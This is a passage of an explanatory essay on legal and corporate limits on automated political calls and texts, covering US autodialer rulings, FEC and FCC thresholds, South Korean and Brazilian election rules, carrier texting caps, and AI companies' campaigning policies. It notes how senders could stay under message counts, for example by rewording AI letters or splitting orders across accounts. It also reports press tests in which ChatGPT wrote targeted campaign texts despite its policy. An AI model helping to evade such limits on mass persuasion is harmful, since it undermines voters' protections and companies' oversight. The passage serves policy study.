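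The judges held that "number" in "number generator" means a telephone number. The definition first mentions "telephone numbers" and ends with equipment that can dial "such numbers", which can't refer to LeadIDs because they aren't dialed. The judges said that switching to another kind of number in between would make the definition a "confusion sandwich". They added that shuffling a customer list doesn't cause the harms Congress described, such as calls to police stations, because police stations don't usually request insurance quotes and so are unlikely to be on the list.

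The court also checked the source of the Supreme Court's example, a brief from PACE, the call-center trade group. The "preproduced list" in that brief consisted of telephone numbers that a machine had generated at random or in sequence. This is the strongest answer to the plaintiffs because it shows that the example concerned a device from the era of random dialing, not a modern customer list.

The next month, another Ninth Circuit panel applied *Borden* in *Brickman v. Meta* (2022), where the plaintiff objected to texts announcing friends' birthdays. He conceded that consumers had given Facebook their numbers but argued that a number generator decided the order in which the system stored and dialed them. The panel had to follow *Borden*, but a majority also said that it agreed with that decision, according to MS Law Group.

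*Borden* is slightly narrower than the Supreme Court's wording. The Supreme Court required a generator used to store or produce numbers, while the Ninth Circuit required equipment that generates the telephone numbers themselves. That is close to the trial judge's reading in *Gadelhak*, which Barrett had rejected on grammatical grounds. In practice it has made the rule simpler, since a sender whose software can't generate phone numbers faces little legal risk under it.

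### An autodialer claim in 2026

*Robertson v. TrueAccord*, which a federal court in Texas decided on February 19, 2026, shows how hard these claims have become to win. The plaintiff received texts from a debt collector in May and June 2025 and alleged that an autodialer had sent them. The texts came from a short code, an abbreviated number that businesses use for bulk texting. TCPAWorld's *IMPLAUSIBLE* reports that the judge dismissed the claim before the plaintiff could demand any evidence about the equipment.

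The judge found the short code inconclusive, since it doesn't show where the phone numbers came from. Each text also gave the amount of a specific debt, which couldn't be matched to a made-up phone number, so the judge thought it implausible that a machine that makes up numbers had sent the texts. TCPAWorld, a blog for businesses that defend these suits, noted that a handful of other recent decisions had treated a short code or similar signs of mass texting as enough to let a claim continue.

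Under this reasoning, personalization helps the sender. A message that mentions the recipient's name, debt or voting history is evidence that the sender chose the recipient from a database. An AI system that writes a different text to each voter would produce the same evidence, even if it sent a million texts without human involvement. The autodialer rule is therefore weakest against tailored persuasion, because Congress wrote it for callers who did not know whom they were calling.

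### Florida's "or" and "and"

A legislature can cover list dialers by leaving the number generator out of its definition. Several states already had their own autodialer definitions when the Supreme Court ruled, and a legal alert on JD Supra warned businesses that those laws might not follow *Duguid*. Within months, Florida adopted a much broader definition. A 2021 amendment to the Florida Telephone Solicitation Act required written consent for sales calls and texts that used an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. In 2023 the legislature changed the phrase to "selection and dialing".

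Suppose an employee of a pest-control company ticks 2,000 names in the customer file, and software then texts an advertisement to all of them. The 2021 wording required the company to have written consent because a machine did the dialing, but the 2023 wording doesn't, because a person selected the recipients.

If the software had both picked the 2,000 customers and texted them, the company would need consent under either version. The Florida law therefore still covers some list dialers that the federal definition misses. But the company can avoid it by having a person do one of the two steps, whichever is cheaper. Hilton's click-to-call system divided the steps the other way, with software picking the customers and a clerk clicking to call them. Under "or", the software's selection was enough for the law to cover such a system. Under "and", the outcome depends on whether a click counts as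 dialing, which courts had argued about for years under the federal law.

The 2023 wording also leaves unclear what counts as selection. An employee might type "customers with no visit in the past year" and let the software compile the list. The employee chose the criterion and the software found the people, so either could be said to have selected them.

The Florida law covers only calls and texts that try to sell something, so campaign messages fall outside both versions. This limit made the broad 2021 wording workable, because people could text a party invitation without risking a lawsuit. Extending the law only to political messages would probably make it content-based, like Montana's, while covering every subject would again expose ordinary smartphone users to lawsuits.

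### What remains of the automation line

Almost no calling or texting system in ordinary use now meets the federal definition of an autodialer, because businesses and campaigns work from lists. After *Duguid*, businesses had much less reason to use click-to-call systems like the one at Hilton Grand Vacations, because they could let software dial their customers directly as long as a live person talked to those who answered.

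Federal TCPA suits in California fell 41 percent after the ruling, from 305 in the six months before it to 178 in the six months after, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2021), the legal arm of a business lobby. California had accounted for nearly a third of all such suits in the country. The national decline was probably smaller, because *Marks* had made California one of the easiest places to bring an autodialer claim.

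Lawsuits shifted to the parts of the Act that don't depend on how a machine gets its phone numbers, mainly the rules on recorded voices and the do-not-call list. The voice rule was useful to plaintiffs such as Tabitha Evans, whose case the Eleventh Circuit decided together with Glasser's. The court rejected her autodialer theory but held that a recorded or artificial voice was an independent basis for liability.

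Neither route helps much against political texts. Campaigns are exempt from the do-not-call list, and an ordinary text contains no voice. A campaign can therefore use software to text a million cellphones from a voter file without consent, as long as the system has no number generator. Since 2021, the autodialer rule has given campaigns little reason to have volunteers click to send each text. A recorded call to the same voters would still need their consent.

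## Limits that count messages in election law, 2002 to 2026

In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide how much automation is too much. Election officials in several countries had already begun counting letters, calls or texts instead, with consequences for senders who pass a set number. The main American thresholds are 500 similar letters or calls in 30 days, and three recorded calls from one caller to one home. South Korea allows each candidate eight automated text broadcasts. Brazil's electoral court bans mass messaging without setting a number.

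### The 500-message threshold in American campaign finance

Congress rewrote federal campaign-finance law in 2002, and the definitions the Federal Election Commission (FEC) adopted that year are still in force. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a mass mailing as more than 500 identical or "substantially similar" pieces mailed or faxed within 30 days, and a telephone bank as more than 500 such calls in the same period.

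A committee may send any number of letters, but once it sends more than 500, they become a "public communication", a category that also includes television, newspaper and billboard advertising. A political committee must then state on each letter who paid for it, as must anyone else whose letters expressly urge a vote for or against a federal candidate.

State and local parties must also use money raised under the federal donation limits to pay for any public communication that promotes or attacks a candidate for federal office, which counts as "federal election activity". A state party's letter attacking a Senate candidate meets the mass-mailing definition if the party mails 600 copies, but not if it mails 400.

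The definitions apply whether a person or a machine sends the messages, so 501 calls are a telephone bank whether volunteers read a script or the calls are recorded. The definitions exclude email and internet messages, though a separate FEC rule requires a political committee to identify itself in email once it sends more than 500 similar messages. It is less clear whether they cover text messages, because the definition of a telephone bank mentions only "telephone calls", while the FEC's definition of get-out-the-vote work lists phone banks and text messaging separately.

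### Ten thousand letters written by AI

The threshold depends on the phrase "substantially similar", which under the regulation includes messages that share "substantially the same template or language" but differ in minor ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The drafters had mail merge in mind, where a computer fills in the blanks of a form letter. A campaign that sends 10,000 voters the same letter with different names and towns has sent a mass mailing.

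The campaign could instead give a language model its voter file and ask for a separate letter to each person. A retired nurse might get a page about hospital closures, and a farmer one about fuel prices. The letters would make different arguments and have hardly a sentence in common. They would share only the candidate, the request for a vote and the campaign's instructions to the model.

The FEC could still argue that these letters are substantially similar. The regulation's definition "includes" mail-merge letters, so it could cover other kinds. If every letter has a greeting, one local problem, the candidate's position and a request for a vote, that shared outline might be a template. The regulation also treats customizing by occupation as a minor difference, and the farmer's letter differs because the recipient is a farmer.

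The campaign's reading fits the regulation's wording better. The test is what the letters contain, and the model's instructions don't appear in any of them. Mentioning a voter's occupation is a minor change, but choosing a different subject and argument because of it is a large one. The FEC might then rely on the end of its definition of a public communication, which covers "any other form of general public political advertising". But if that phrase covered any large batch of letters, the threshold of 500 similar ones would have no purpose.

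The threshold is more than 500 similar letters, so a campaign could write to 10,000 people and avoid the rule by sending 20 materially different letters to 500 people each. A copywriter could have written those letters in 2002, though few campaigns would have paid for 20 versions to avoid printing a line about who paid. Software makes the extra versions almost free, and a campaign may want them anyway because they suit their readers better, so it could fall outside the rule without trying to.

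Without the similarity test, an office that answered 600 people's separate questions in a month would have sent a mass mailing. California's law, reproduced in *Mass Mailing Rules for Candidates* by the city of South San Francisco, addresses that problem more directly by exempting letters sent in response to an unsolicited request or inquiry. The law defines a mass mailing as more than 200 substantially similar pieces, and it requires the sender's name and address on the outside of each piece and on at least one insert.

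A legislature could keep California's exception for replies and drop the similarity test. The 10,000 AI letters would then count, because nobody asked for them, and the 600 answers would not. The letters would still only have to identify their sender.

Some FEC rules already apply regardless of how many messages are sent. Urging people to vote is get-out-the-vote activity no matter how many people a party contacts, unless the appeal is a brief aside in a message about something else. The definition also covers individually written letters, because it depends on what the letters ask people to do. An official has to read the letters to apply it, which wouldn't be necessary under a limit based on the number of messages.

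### Three recorded calls to a home in 30 days

The FCC limits recorded political calls by number, regardless of their wording. From 1992, a campaign could make unlimited recorded calls to a home line without consent. A 2019 law on robocalls then required the FCC to limit how many such calls one caller may make to one person. The FCC set the limit at three in any 30 consecutive days, reasoning that this gave noncommercial callers several chances to deliver a message. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a caller needs consent to make a fourth call and must honor a request to stop even within the limit.

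An AI system that composed a new script for every call would reach the cap as fast as one that repeated a single recording. Having a volunteer dial the number doesn't avoid the cap, because the cap, like the TCPA's voice trigger, depends on what the recipient hears.

Like the TCPA's other per-recipient limits, the cap applies to each caller separately, and many callers are active during an election. Suppose a ballot has eight contests with two candidates each, and all the candidates, two party committees and twelve outside groups make recorded calls. Each of these 30 callers may call three times, so a household can lawfully receive 90 recorded calls in the 30 days before the election, an average of three a day. The household would have to make 30 separate requests to stop them all.

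Callers can also bunch their calls. A campaign that last called more than 30 days ago can make all three calls in the final three days. If five allied committees do the same, a household can get 18 calls for one candidate in those three days. The regulation limits calls by "the caller" but doesn't explain when committees that share aims or a consultant count as one caller.

A cap on the total number of recorded calls each household receives would require a central record of all such calls and a way to decide which campaigns could make them. First come, first served would favor the earliest callers. The per-caller cap avoids these problems and is the kind of limit *Buckley* threatens least. Political callers also seem able to accept it. In August 2026 the advocacy group Club for Growth proposed the same limit for recorded and AI-voice political calls made to cellphones without consent, and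 the request was still pending in late October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

### South Korea's eight broadcasts

South Korea's Public Official Election Act caps the number of campaign texts. The official casebook for the June 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), explains the rule with examples of what campaigns may and may not do.

The ceiling applies to automated bulk texting. A text is automated if it goes to more than 20 people at the same time, or if it goes to 20 or fewer but a program chooses the recipients. Only candidates and registered preliminary candidates may send texts this way, and each may do so eight times in total, from one phone number registered with the election commission. Each text must carry a label as campaign information, the candidate's number, a number for reporting illegally collected data, and an easy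 way to refuse further texts.

The Act also forbids anyone to send campaign messages with a program that generates phone numbers or email addresses by combining digits and letters. This is close to the American definition of an autodialer, but in South Korea it is one of several prohibitions, so a campaign gains little by working from a list instead.

In a 2005 decision quoted in the casebook, the South Korean Supreme Court justified the limit by saying that electronic messages are a one-way form of campaigning and that unrestricted use would lead to indiscriminate sending, a flood of election publicity and overheated contests. These harms to the election as a whole would suggest a cap on the total number of texts, but the law instead limits each candidate to eight broadcasts. A candidate with 500,000 voters' numbers can therefore send 4 million texts, while a candidate with 1,000 numbers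 can send only 8,000.

The rule gives each voter some protection, since no candidate can send the same person more than eight automated texts. As with the American cap on calls, the total depends on the number of candidates, so ten of them could send 80. Voters complained of fatigue before the 2020 general election, and some were getting texts from candidates in other districts, according to Kim's *How Did You Get My Number?*. In July 2026 the lawmaker Lee Kang-il introduced a bill to allow paid advertising on social media, arguing in part that it would spare voters the stress of campaign texts. 이 (2026), in *“SNS 광고 허용” 이강일 의원, 공직선거법 개정 추진*, also reported the complaint that each bulk text costs candidates a lot.

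The limit of eight bulk texts also doesn't apply to email, and the casebook treats messages on KakaoTalk, a Korean chat app, the same way. If a candidate hires a company to send the emails or messages, the labels become compulsory, but there is still no cap. The casebook cites a 2011 Constitutional Court decision that online political expression by ordinary voters deserves active encouragement.

Counting messages still requires some judgment about content. Anyone may send automated holiday greetings, and these don't use up a broadcast if they contain no campaigning, so somebody has to decide when a greeting becomes a campaign message. Courts faced this question after a candidate in Mokpo sent 27,765 texts in 64 rounds through a texting website around the time he registered for the 2016 general election. An appeals court acquitted him over some of the texts because it wasn't clear to voters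 that they were meant to get him elected. 신 reported that the Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that texts sent so close to registration can be campaigning even if they don't ask for support.

### Sending by hand in groups of twenty

Campaigns can use the figure of 20 to plan texts that stay outside the automated category. The casebook permits a person to set up groups of up to 20 contacts in a phone's own address book and text one group after another. These texts don't count as automated, so anyone entitled to campaign may send them at any time, and the limit of eight doesn't apply. But the casebook forbids using an internet phone program that keeps texting 20 people at a time after a single press of the button.

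This line is more precise than anything the FCC wrote about human intervention, because it requires a person to act for each group and fixes the group's size. It still allows high volume. A sender can reach 100,000 voters with 5,000 presses, which take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. An American volunteer who clicks once per voter in peer-to-peer texting would need about 67 hours at 1,500 texts an hour.

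South Korean law also limits hand-sending by restricting pay. A campaign may pay its registered election staff, but the casebook lists it as a violation to pay anyone else to send messages meant to influence the election. Under the TCPA, by contrast, a campaign can hire people to click send. The South Korean rule keeps some of the limit that labor used to impose, because a candidate needs enough willing supporters to send the messages.

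Prosecutors allege that a campaign for governor broke these limits on labor. On December 1, 2026, they charged Shin Yong-han, the governor of North Chungcheong Province, and seven others over texts sent before his party's primary. According to *기소된 신용한 충북지사 “억울함, 법정서 밝힐 것”* (이, 2026), the campaign allegedly opened phones in the names of about ten people and sent some 20,000 texts from them asking party members for support. Shin is also accused of letting someone else pay 37 million won for about 20 senders' wages and other costs. He denies ordering or tolerating anything illegal and says he had no motive because he led almost every poll.

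Police had referred 22 people to prosecutors in November, including some who lent their names and some who sent the texts, according to *‘공직선거법 위반’ 신용한 충북도지사 재판행* (윤, 2026). A court had earlier refused to jail two campaign officials before trial. Police thought the texts had a considerable effect on the primary, according to *‘불법 선거운동 의혹’ 신용한 충북지사 법정 선다* (이, 2026).

The news accounts don't give the size of each batch, so they don't show whether the senders kept to 20. If the allegation is true, the campaign paid 37 million won to have people send 20,000 texts, or 1,850 won each, and had to find people willing to lend their names. The Mokpo candidate's texts, sent through a website, cost 1.24 million won, or about 45 won each. That is a difference of about forty times per text, though the comparison is rough because the larger sum covers more than wages and the senders may have done other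 work.

The alleged use of ten people's phones also shows why the law makes a candidate register one number for automated texts. An investigator can then count the broadcasts from a single set of phone records. Hand-sent texts can come from any supporter's phone, so an investigator first has to find out which phones the campaign used.

### Brazil's ban on mass messaging

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes detailed campaign rules as well as judging disputes, restricted mass messaging after the 2018 presidential election. Ten days before the runoff, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had reported that businesses were paying agencies to send bulk WhatsApp messages against the Workers' Party, whose candidate lost to Jair Bolsonaro. Companies may not fund Brazilian campaigns, so the spending would have been illegal whatever the messages said.

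The court set out the ban in Resolution 23.610 of 2019 and revised it in 2021. In the version used for the 2022 election, mass messaging meant the coordinated sending, sharing or forwarding of the same content, or variations of it, to a large number of people. The rule forbade this if the recipients had not consented, or if the sender used outside tools in breach of the messaging service's terms.

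Because the definition doesn't mention machines, fifty people who forward a campaign's message by hand to thousands of strangers can break the rule as easily as a program can. Rewording the message for each group doesn't avoid the rule, because variations count too. The drafters covered the two easiest ways around a volume rule, but doing so made the limit less certain. A "large number" might be 500 people or 50,000, so a supporter who forwards a video to several family and neighborhood groups can't know the limit beforehand.

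In October 2021 the court unanimously dismissed two cases over the 2018 messages that sought to remove Bolsonaro and his vice president from office. The judges found too little evidence of what the messages contained and how far they had spread, which would have been hard to reconstruct three years later from private, encrypted chats. The court said that mass messaging with disinformation could in future count as an abuse of economic power, for which a candidate can be removed from office. The factors it listed included the content of the messages, their reach, the candidate's part in them and business funding. A sender could therefore break the rule through volume alone, but the most serious penalty would also depend on what the messages said.

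### Different messages and human senders

AI writing and human clicking test these definitions in different places.

| Rule | What officials count | If every message is different | If a person presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass mailing or telephone bank | More than 500 similar letters or calls in 30 days | Probably escapes | Still counts |
| US cap on recorded calls to homes | Three calls per caller to each line in 30 days | Still counts | Still counts, unless a live person speaks |
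| South Korean bulk texts | Eight broadcasts per candidate | Still counts | Escapes, in groups of 20 or fewer |
| Brazilian mass messaging | The same content or variations, sent to a large number | Depends on what a variation is | Still counts |

The South Korean rule works well for AI-written texts because it defines automation by how the recipients are chosen. A program that wrote to voters one at a time, each in different words, would still be choosing the recipients itself. The limit of eight broadcasts would be harder to apply because it assumes that a campaign sends its texts in separate rounds. If the program sent texts continuously for a week, an official would have to decide whether that was one broadcast or thousands.

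Brazil's rule comes closest to covering both cases, but its reach depends on the word "variations". Two hundred rewordings of one accusation are variations of the same content. A letter about hospitals and a letter about fuel prices are much less clearly variations, even if one campaign sent both with the same aim. If the court treated any two messages supporting the same candidate as variations of each other, the rule would cover all unsolicited campaign messages sent to many people.

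A legislature could write that rule explicitly and count every unsolicited message from one campaign, regardless of its wording or whether a person sent it by hand. The rule would also cover volunteers who phone their neighbors, a serious drawback if exceeding the limit led to a ban. The FEC's threshold already covers volunteers who read from a shared script, but the burden is bearable because the campaign mostly has to disclose who paid. A limit that campaigns can't avoid by rewording messages or sending them by hand is therefore easiest to justify when exceeding it triggers disclosure. The legislature would still have to define what counts as one campaign. Otherwise, senders could divide the messages among allied committees, as they can under the FCC's three-call limit.

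## Limits set by AI companies and phone carriers, 2020 to 2026

Mobile carriers and AI companies have set their own limits on political messages. They have more freedom to do so than a legislature, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private firms. They also hold some of the information a legislature would need to enforce a limit on the number of messages a campaign sends. Carriers can see how many texts a registered sender sends, and AI companies can see what users ask their models to write.

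### How carriers ration bulk texts

Campaigns that send texts with software usually use an ordinary-looking ten-digit number, which the industry calls a 10DLC ("ten-digit long code") number. Several mobile operators and the company Kaleyra created the Campaign Registry to collect information about every such number. Deutsche Telekom, the German parent of T-Mobile, describes the registry as an effort to discourage spam. A sender registers its organization and then each texting program it wants to run.

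Having volunteers click "send" doesn't exempt a campaign from registering with phone carriers. In *Peer-to-Peer Texting*, the campaign consultant Fuld wrote that most peer-to-peer platforms complied with the TCPA, but warned that carriers could still make them hard to use because the major networks required the platforms' users to register.

According to the Amazon Web Services guide *United States 10DLC registration*, AT&T limits how many messages registered senders can send per second and T-Mobile limits how many they can send per day, while Verizon publishes no limit and relies on a filter. T-Mobile's limit depends on a trust score, which an algorithm calculates from factors such as the organization's age and size and whether its address matches its tax records. The texting vendor Daisychain lists the tiers on its help page *Phone Number Registration*.

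Suppose a group wants to text 600,000 people once. About a third of a typical texting list are T-Mobile customers, according to *What are rate limits?*, a help page from the vendor Scale to Win, so T-Mobile would have to deliver about 200,000 of the texts.

| Sender's trust score | T-Mobile's daily limit | Days to reach 200,000 T-Mobile customers |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 | 200,000 | 1 |
| 50 to 74 | 40,000 | 5 |
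| 25 to 49 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 to 24 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Verified political committee | None | 1 or less |

The limits count segments of up to 160 characters, so a 200-character text counts as two. T-Mobile immediately rejects texts over its limit, while AT&T queues them and sends them later. According to Scale to Win, senders very rarely exceed AT&T's speed limit. It can happen in peer-to-peer mode, where volunteers set the pace, but in automatic mode the software slows itself down.

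### Verified campaigns have no daily limit

The last row of the table covers candidates, parties and other political committees that have verified their identity through the nonprofit Campaign Verify. According to *Requirements for Successful 10DLC Registration*, a guide for users of the texting platform Prompt.io, Campaign Verify sends a six-digit PIN to the email address, phone number or postal address on the campaign's official filing. The campaign gives the PIN to its texting vendor, which uses it to get an authorization token. Verification costs $95, according to Daisychain's *About "Campaign Verify"*. A verified campaign can send T-Mobile customers unlimited texts each day, according to Solidarity Tech's *Campaign Verification*.

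AT&T's rate limit is also high. Daisychain gives a typical ceiling of 4,500 segments a minute for a political committee. Reaching it would take 180 volunteers, each clicking to send 1,500 texts an hour without a break.

For candidates and parties, the carriers' system is mostly an identity check. The daily limits apply to groups that can't get verified as political committees. Deutsche Telekom's *10 DLC Campaigns Overview* lists the political category on some carriers as open to "527" organizations, which exist mainly to influence elections, but closed to "501(c)(4)" groups, the nonprofits that campaign on issues. A nonprofit criticizing a party's record might therefore need weeks to text a list of T-Mobile customers that the party could text in a day.

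A state that wrote this rule into law would have trouble defending it, because the rule caps a sender's total audience, as the spending limits in *Buckley* did, and favors some political speakers over others.

### The complaint about private rationing

Fuld complained that registration was vague and slow, and that it removed the speed that had made peer-to-peer texting useful. Critics can also object that a private scoring system limits how many people a group may reach. The score is higher for older and larger groups, so a new neighborhood group may start near the bottom however careful it is. The group also can't bring a First Amendment claim against T-Mobile.

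Carriers argue that registration discourages spam, and the argument has some merit. A recipient's carrier can trace a registered number to an organization, which the TCPA's autodialer rule never made possible. A low-scoring sender can also appeal its limit, and T-Mobile sets no daily cap on texts from toll-free numbers. But preventing spam justifies the identity check better than it justifies the caps. The caps can hold a nonprofit to 2,000 texts a day even after it has shown who it is, while a verified campaign can send a million unwanted texts.

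The effect on political texting is hard to measure. Fuld cited an estimate by the call-blocking company RoboKiller of more than 2 billion political texts in 2020. Fuld expected registration to reduce peer-to-peer texts but thought it was too early to tell. The vendors' figures suggest that verified campaigns lost little capacity.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

Until November 2022, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, required developers to register the applications they built on its models. It then switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

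In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as a forbidden use. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a March 2023 update that narrowed the ban to generating campaign materials in high volumes, targeting them at specific demographics, and building campaign chatbots, with an exception for grassroots advocacy groups. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the company added the "high volumes" wording after the newspaper contacted it. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the *Times* that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here".

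OpenAI did not say what number counts as a high volume, and its changelog has no entry for the change. The forum poster was also confused because a separate OpenAI policy on publishing AI-written content still prohibited material related to political campaigns.

The volume wording lasted less than a year. From January 2024 the ban again covered political campaigning and lobbying in general, with material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics" as its example (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024). OpenAI (2024) said it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion and wouldn't allow campaign applications until it knew more.

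The policy in force since November 20, 2026 also bans "political campaigning", but a help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines the term as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The page forbids automating any of the four steps of a messaging campaign:

- choosing the recipients, by deciding which voter should get which message;
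- sending, by automating outreach or connecting the text to outside distribution tools;
- writing campaign messages at scale;
- holding the conversation, through a public-facing campaign chatbot.

The rule also closes the loophole that peer-to-peer texting used to avoid the TCPA, since it forbids tailored messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". But a campaign may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech or script that a person will deliver, so five hundred volunteers could read voters the same AI-drafted script over the phone. OpenAI therefore distinguishes, as Congress did in 1991, between live speakers and messages that don't need a speaker.

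The help page doesn't define "scaled". Its examples of forbidden output include emails, posts and comments. Because the page applies to every user, a supporter who wants one post for a few dozen followers can't be sure whether it is allowed. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, objected that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy.

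OpenAI still describes its limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company said it would keep the ban while people develop norms for AI in politics, and would not run political ads on its platform.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned all campaigning and lobbying, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). It dropped the general ban in August 2025 because users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* said the new rules would forbid uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. The rules mentioned scale mainly in connection with concealment, barring automated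 messages to voters at scale that hid their artificial origin.

A further revision of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterm elections. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a new section on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, which covers fake accounts and hiding who is behind a message. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalized vote targeting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) still allows the company to throttle a user it suspects of a violation, so it can limit volume as a penalty even when the suspected violation doesn't involve volume.

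Google's general policy on generative AI, as revised in December 2024, prohibited spam and misleading claims about democratic processes but did not ban campaigning as such. Meta's 2024 policy for Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download, prohibited disinformation, spam and passing off the model's output as human, and it also had no clause on political campaigns.

The table shows how these policies would apply to the earlier example of 10,000 letters, each tailored to one voter, if every letter were truthful and named its sender.

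| Policy | What triggers the ban | The 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Political purpose | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, later in 2023 | Volume, targeting or a campaign chatbot | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Political purpose, especially with targeting | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Political purpose combined with scale or automation | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Political purpose | Forbidden |
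| Anthropic, August 2025 | Deception or targeting | Forbidden if based on individual profiles |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Mainly deception | No blanket ban |
| Google, December 2024 | Deception or spam | Allowed unless they count as spam |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, 2024 | Deception or spam | Allowed unless they count as spam |

### Tests by journalists and researchers

In spring 2023 OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier, a program that would flag requests for large volumes of text related to campaigns or lobbying (*OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*). It had just objected to a press release in which FiscalNote, a company that provides data to lobbyists, advertised ChatGPT as a way to boost productivity in the lobbying industry. One of FiscalNote's products helps clients send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI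 didn't object to another, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails.

That August, *The Washington Post* found that ChatGPT still readily wrote targeted campaign messages, as Engadget reported. In 2024, testers produced personalized campaign ads in about five minutes, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* (2024).

The *Post* tried again in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the results. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. Around the start of September, it refused the same prompt because the texts targeted a demographic group. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused the identical request later the same day.

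The *Post* found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Two said they had used it for advertising. The Republican National Committee was the largest political customer, spending roughly $9,700. A subscription doesn't prove a violation, since OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools for internal work. But Wilson said people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts and don't admit it.

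These tests mainly measured how ChatGPT treated single requests. One fundraising email is not a high volume, so when ChatGPT refused to write one, it was enforcing something closer to a ban on political purpose or targeting than a limit on volume.

### What the companies report

The companies' recent reports on political misuse are mostly about deception. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of banned accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel while hiding its operators' Russian origins. The campaign appeared to reach relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI announced bans on "false front" operations in Russia and Iran (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran*). A volume limit would have been a poor way to find the Russian operation, because its main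 offense was hiding who was behind the messages.

*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week, or about five, broke Anthropic's election rules. The rate suggests that ordinary users rarely break these rules, but it is a poor measure of the volume of AI persuasion. The analysis covers Claude's consumer app, and a firm that wanted thousands of letters would more likely connect its own software to the model. It also counts conversations, and a single conversation could produce a text that goes to a million people.

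Anthropic also tests its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which include requests to create campaign content. It reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. Because the prompts are tested one at a time, the results don't show whether the company would notice a customer who sent 10,000 acceptable requests.

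### Why an AI company struggles to count

An AI company sees how many texts its model writes but usually not how many people receive them. A campaign can make one request for a fundraising text and send the result to 500,000 phones. Jacques Savoy, a computer scientist in Switzerland, had two versions of GPT write 740 imitation State of the Union addresses for *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024), which compares their style with that of real presidents. He contacted no voters, but OpenAI warned his organization that it restricted the use of its "scaled services" for political campaigning, and gave it three days to stop or risk losing access.

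Carriers can count texts but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them. To enforce a limit on AI-written texts, someone would have to match a carrier's records with an AI company's, which is harder if the campaign edits the texts before sending them.

Rules on content are easier to enforce than rules on volume because a company can check each request separately. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates and President Biden in the month before the 2024 election. Each request named the person, so ChatGPT could reject it without tracking other requests. To enforce a volume limit, a company has to add up requests and know which accounts belong together. A campaign could split an order for 10,000 letters across 50 accounts, or give the work to several consultants who each have legitimate clients. The Campaign Registry deals with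 part of this problem by tying a sender's limit to its tax number. An AI company could ask business customers for the same information, but requiring it from everyone who uses a chatbot would be much more intrusive.

AI companies can't monitor a model that runs on a campaign's own computer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out that companies like OpenAI, which serve their models over the internet, can enforce their policies by banning users. In January 2024, OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a super PAC that supported him. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The developer of such a model can ban campaigning in the license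 but can't see who breaks the ban. Phone carriers can still limit the output if the campaign sends it by text, but not if it uses email or social media.

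## AI voices under the 1991 law, 2024 to 2026

The TCPA applies to a campaign that uses an AI voice to call people's cellphones, even if the campaign avoids an AI company's usage policy by running its own model. The Act requires consent for calls in "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever software produces the voice. After a hoax in New Hampshire in 2024, the FCC confirmed that this wording covers AI-generated voices. Two years later, a political group asked the FCC for an exception.

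### The New Hampshire calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call included one of his pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey" (Fortune, 2024). It also suggested that voters skip the primary and "save" their votes for November (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026), although voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

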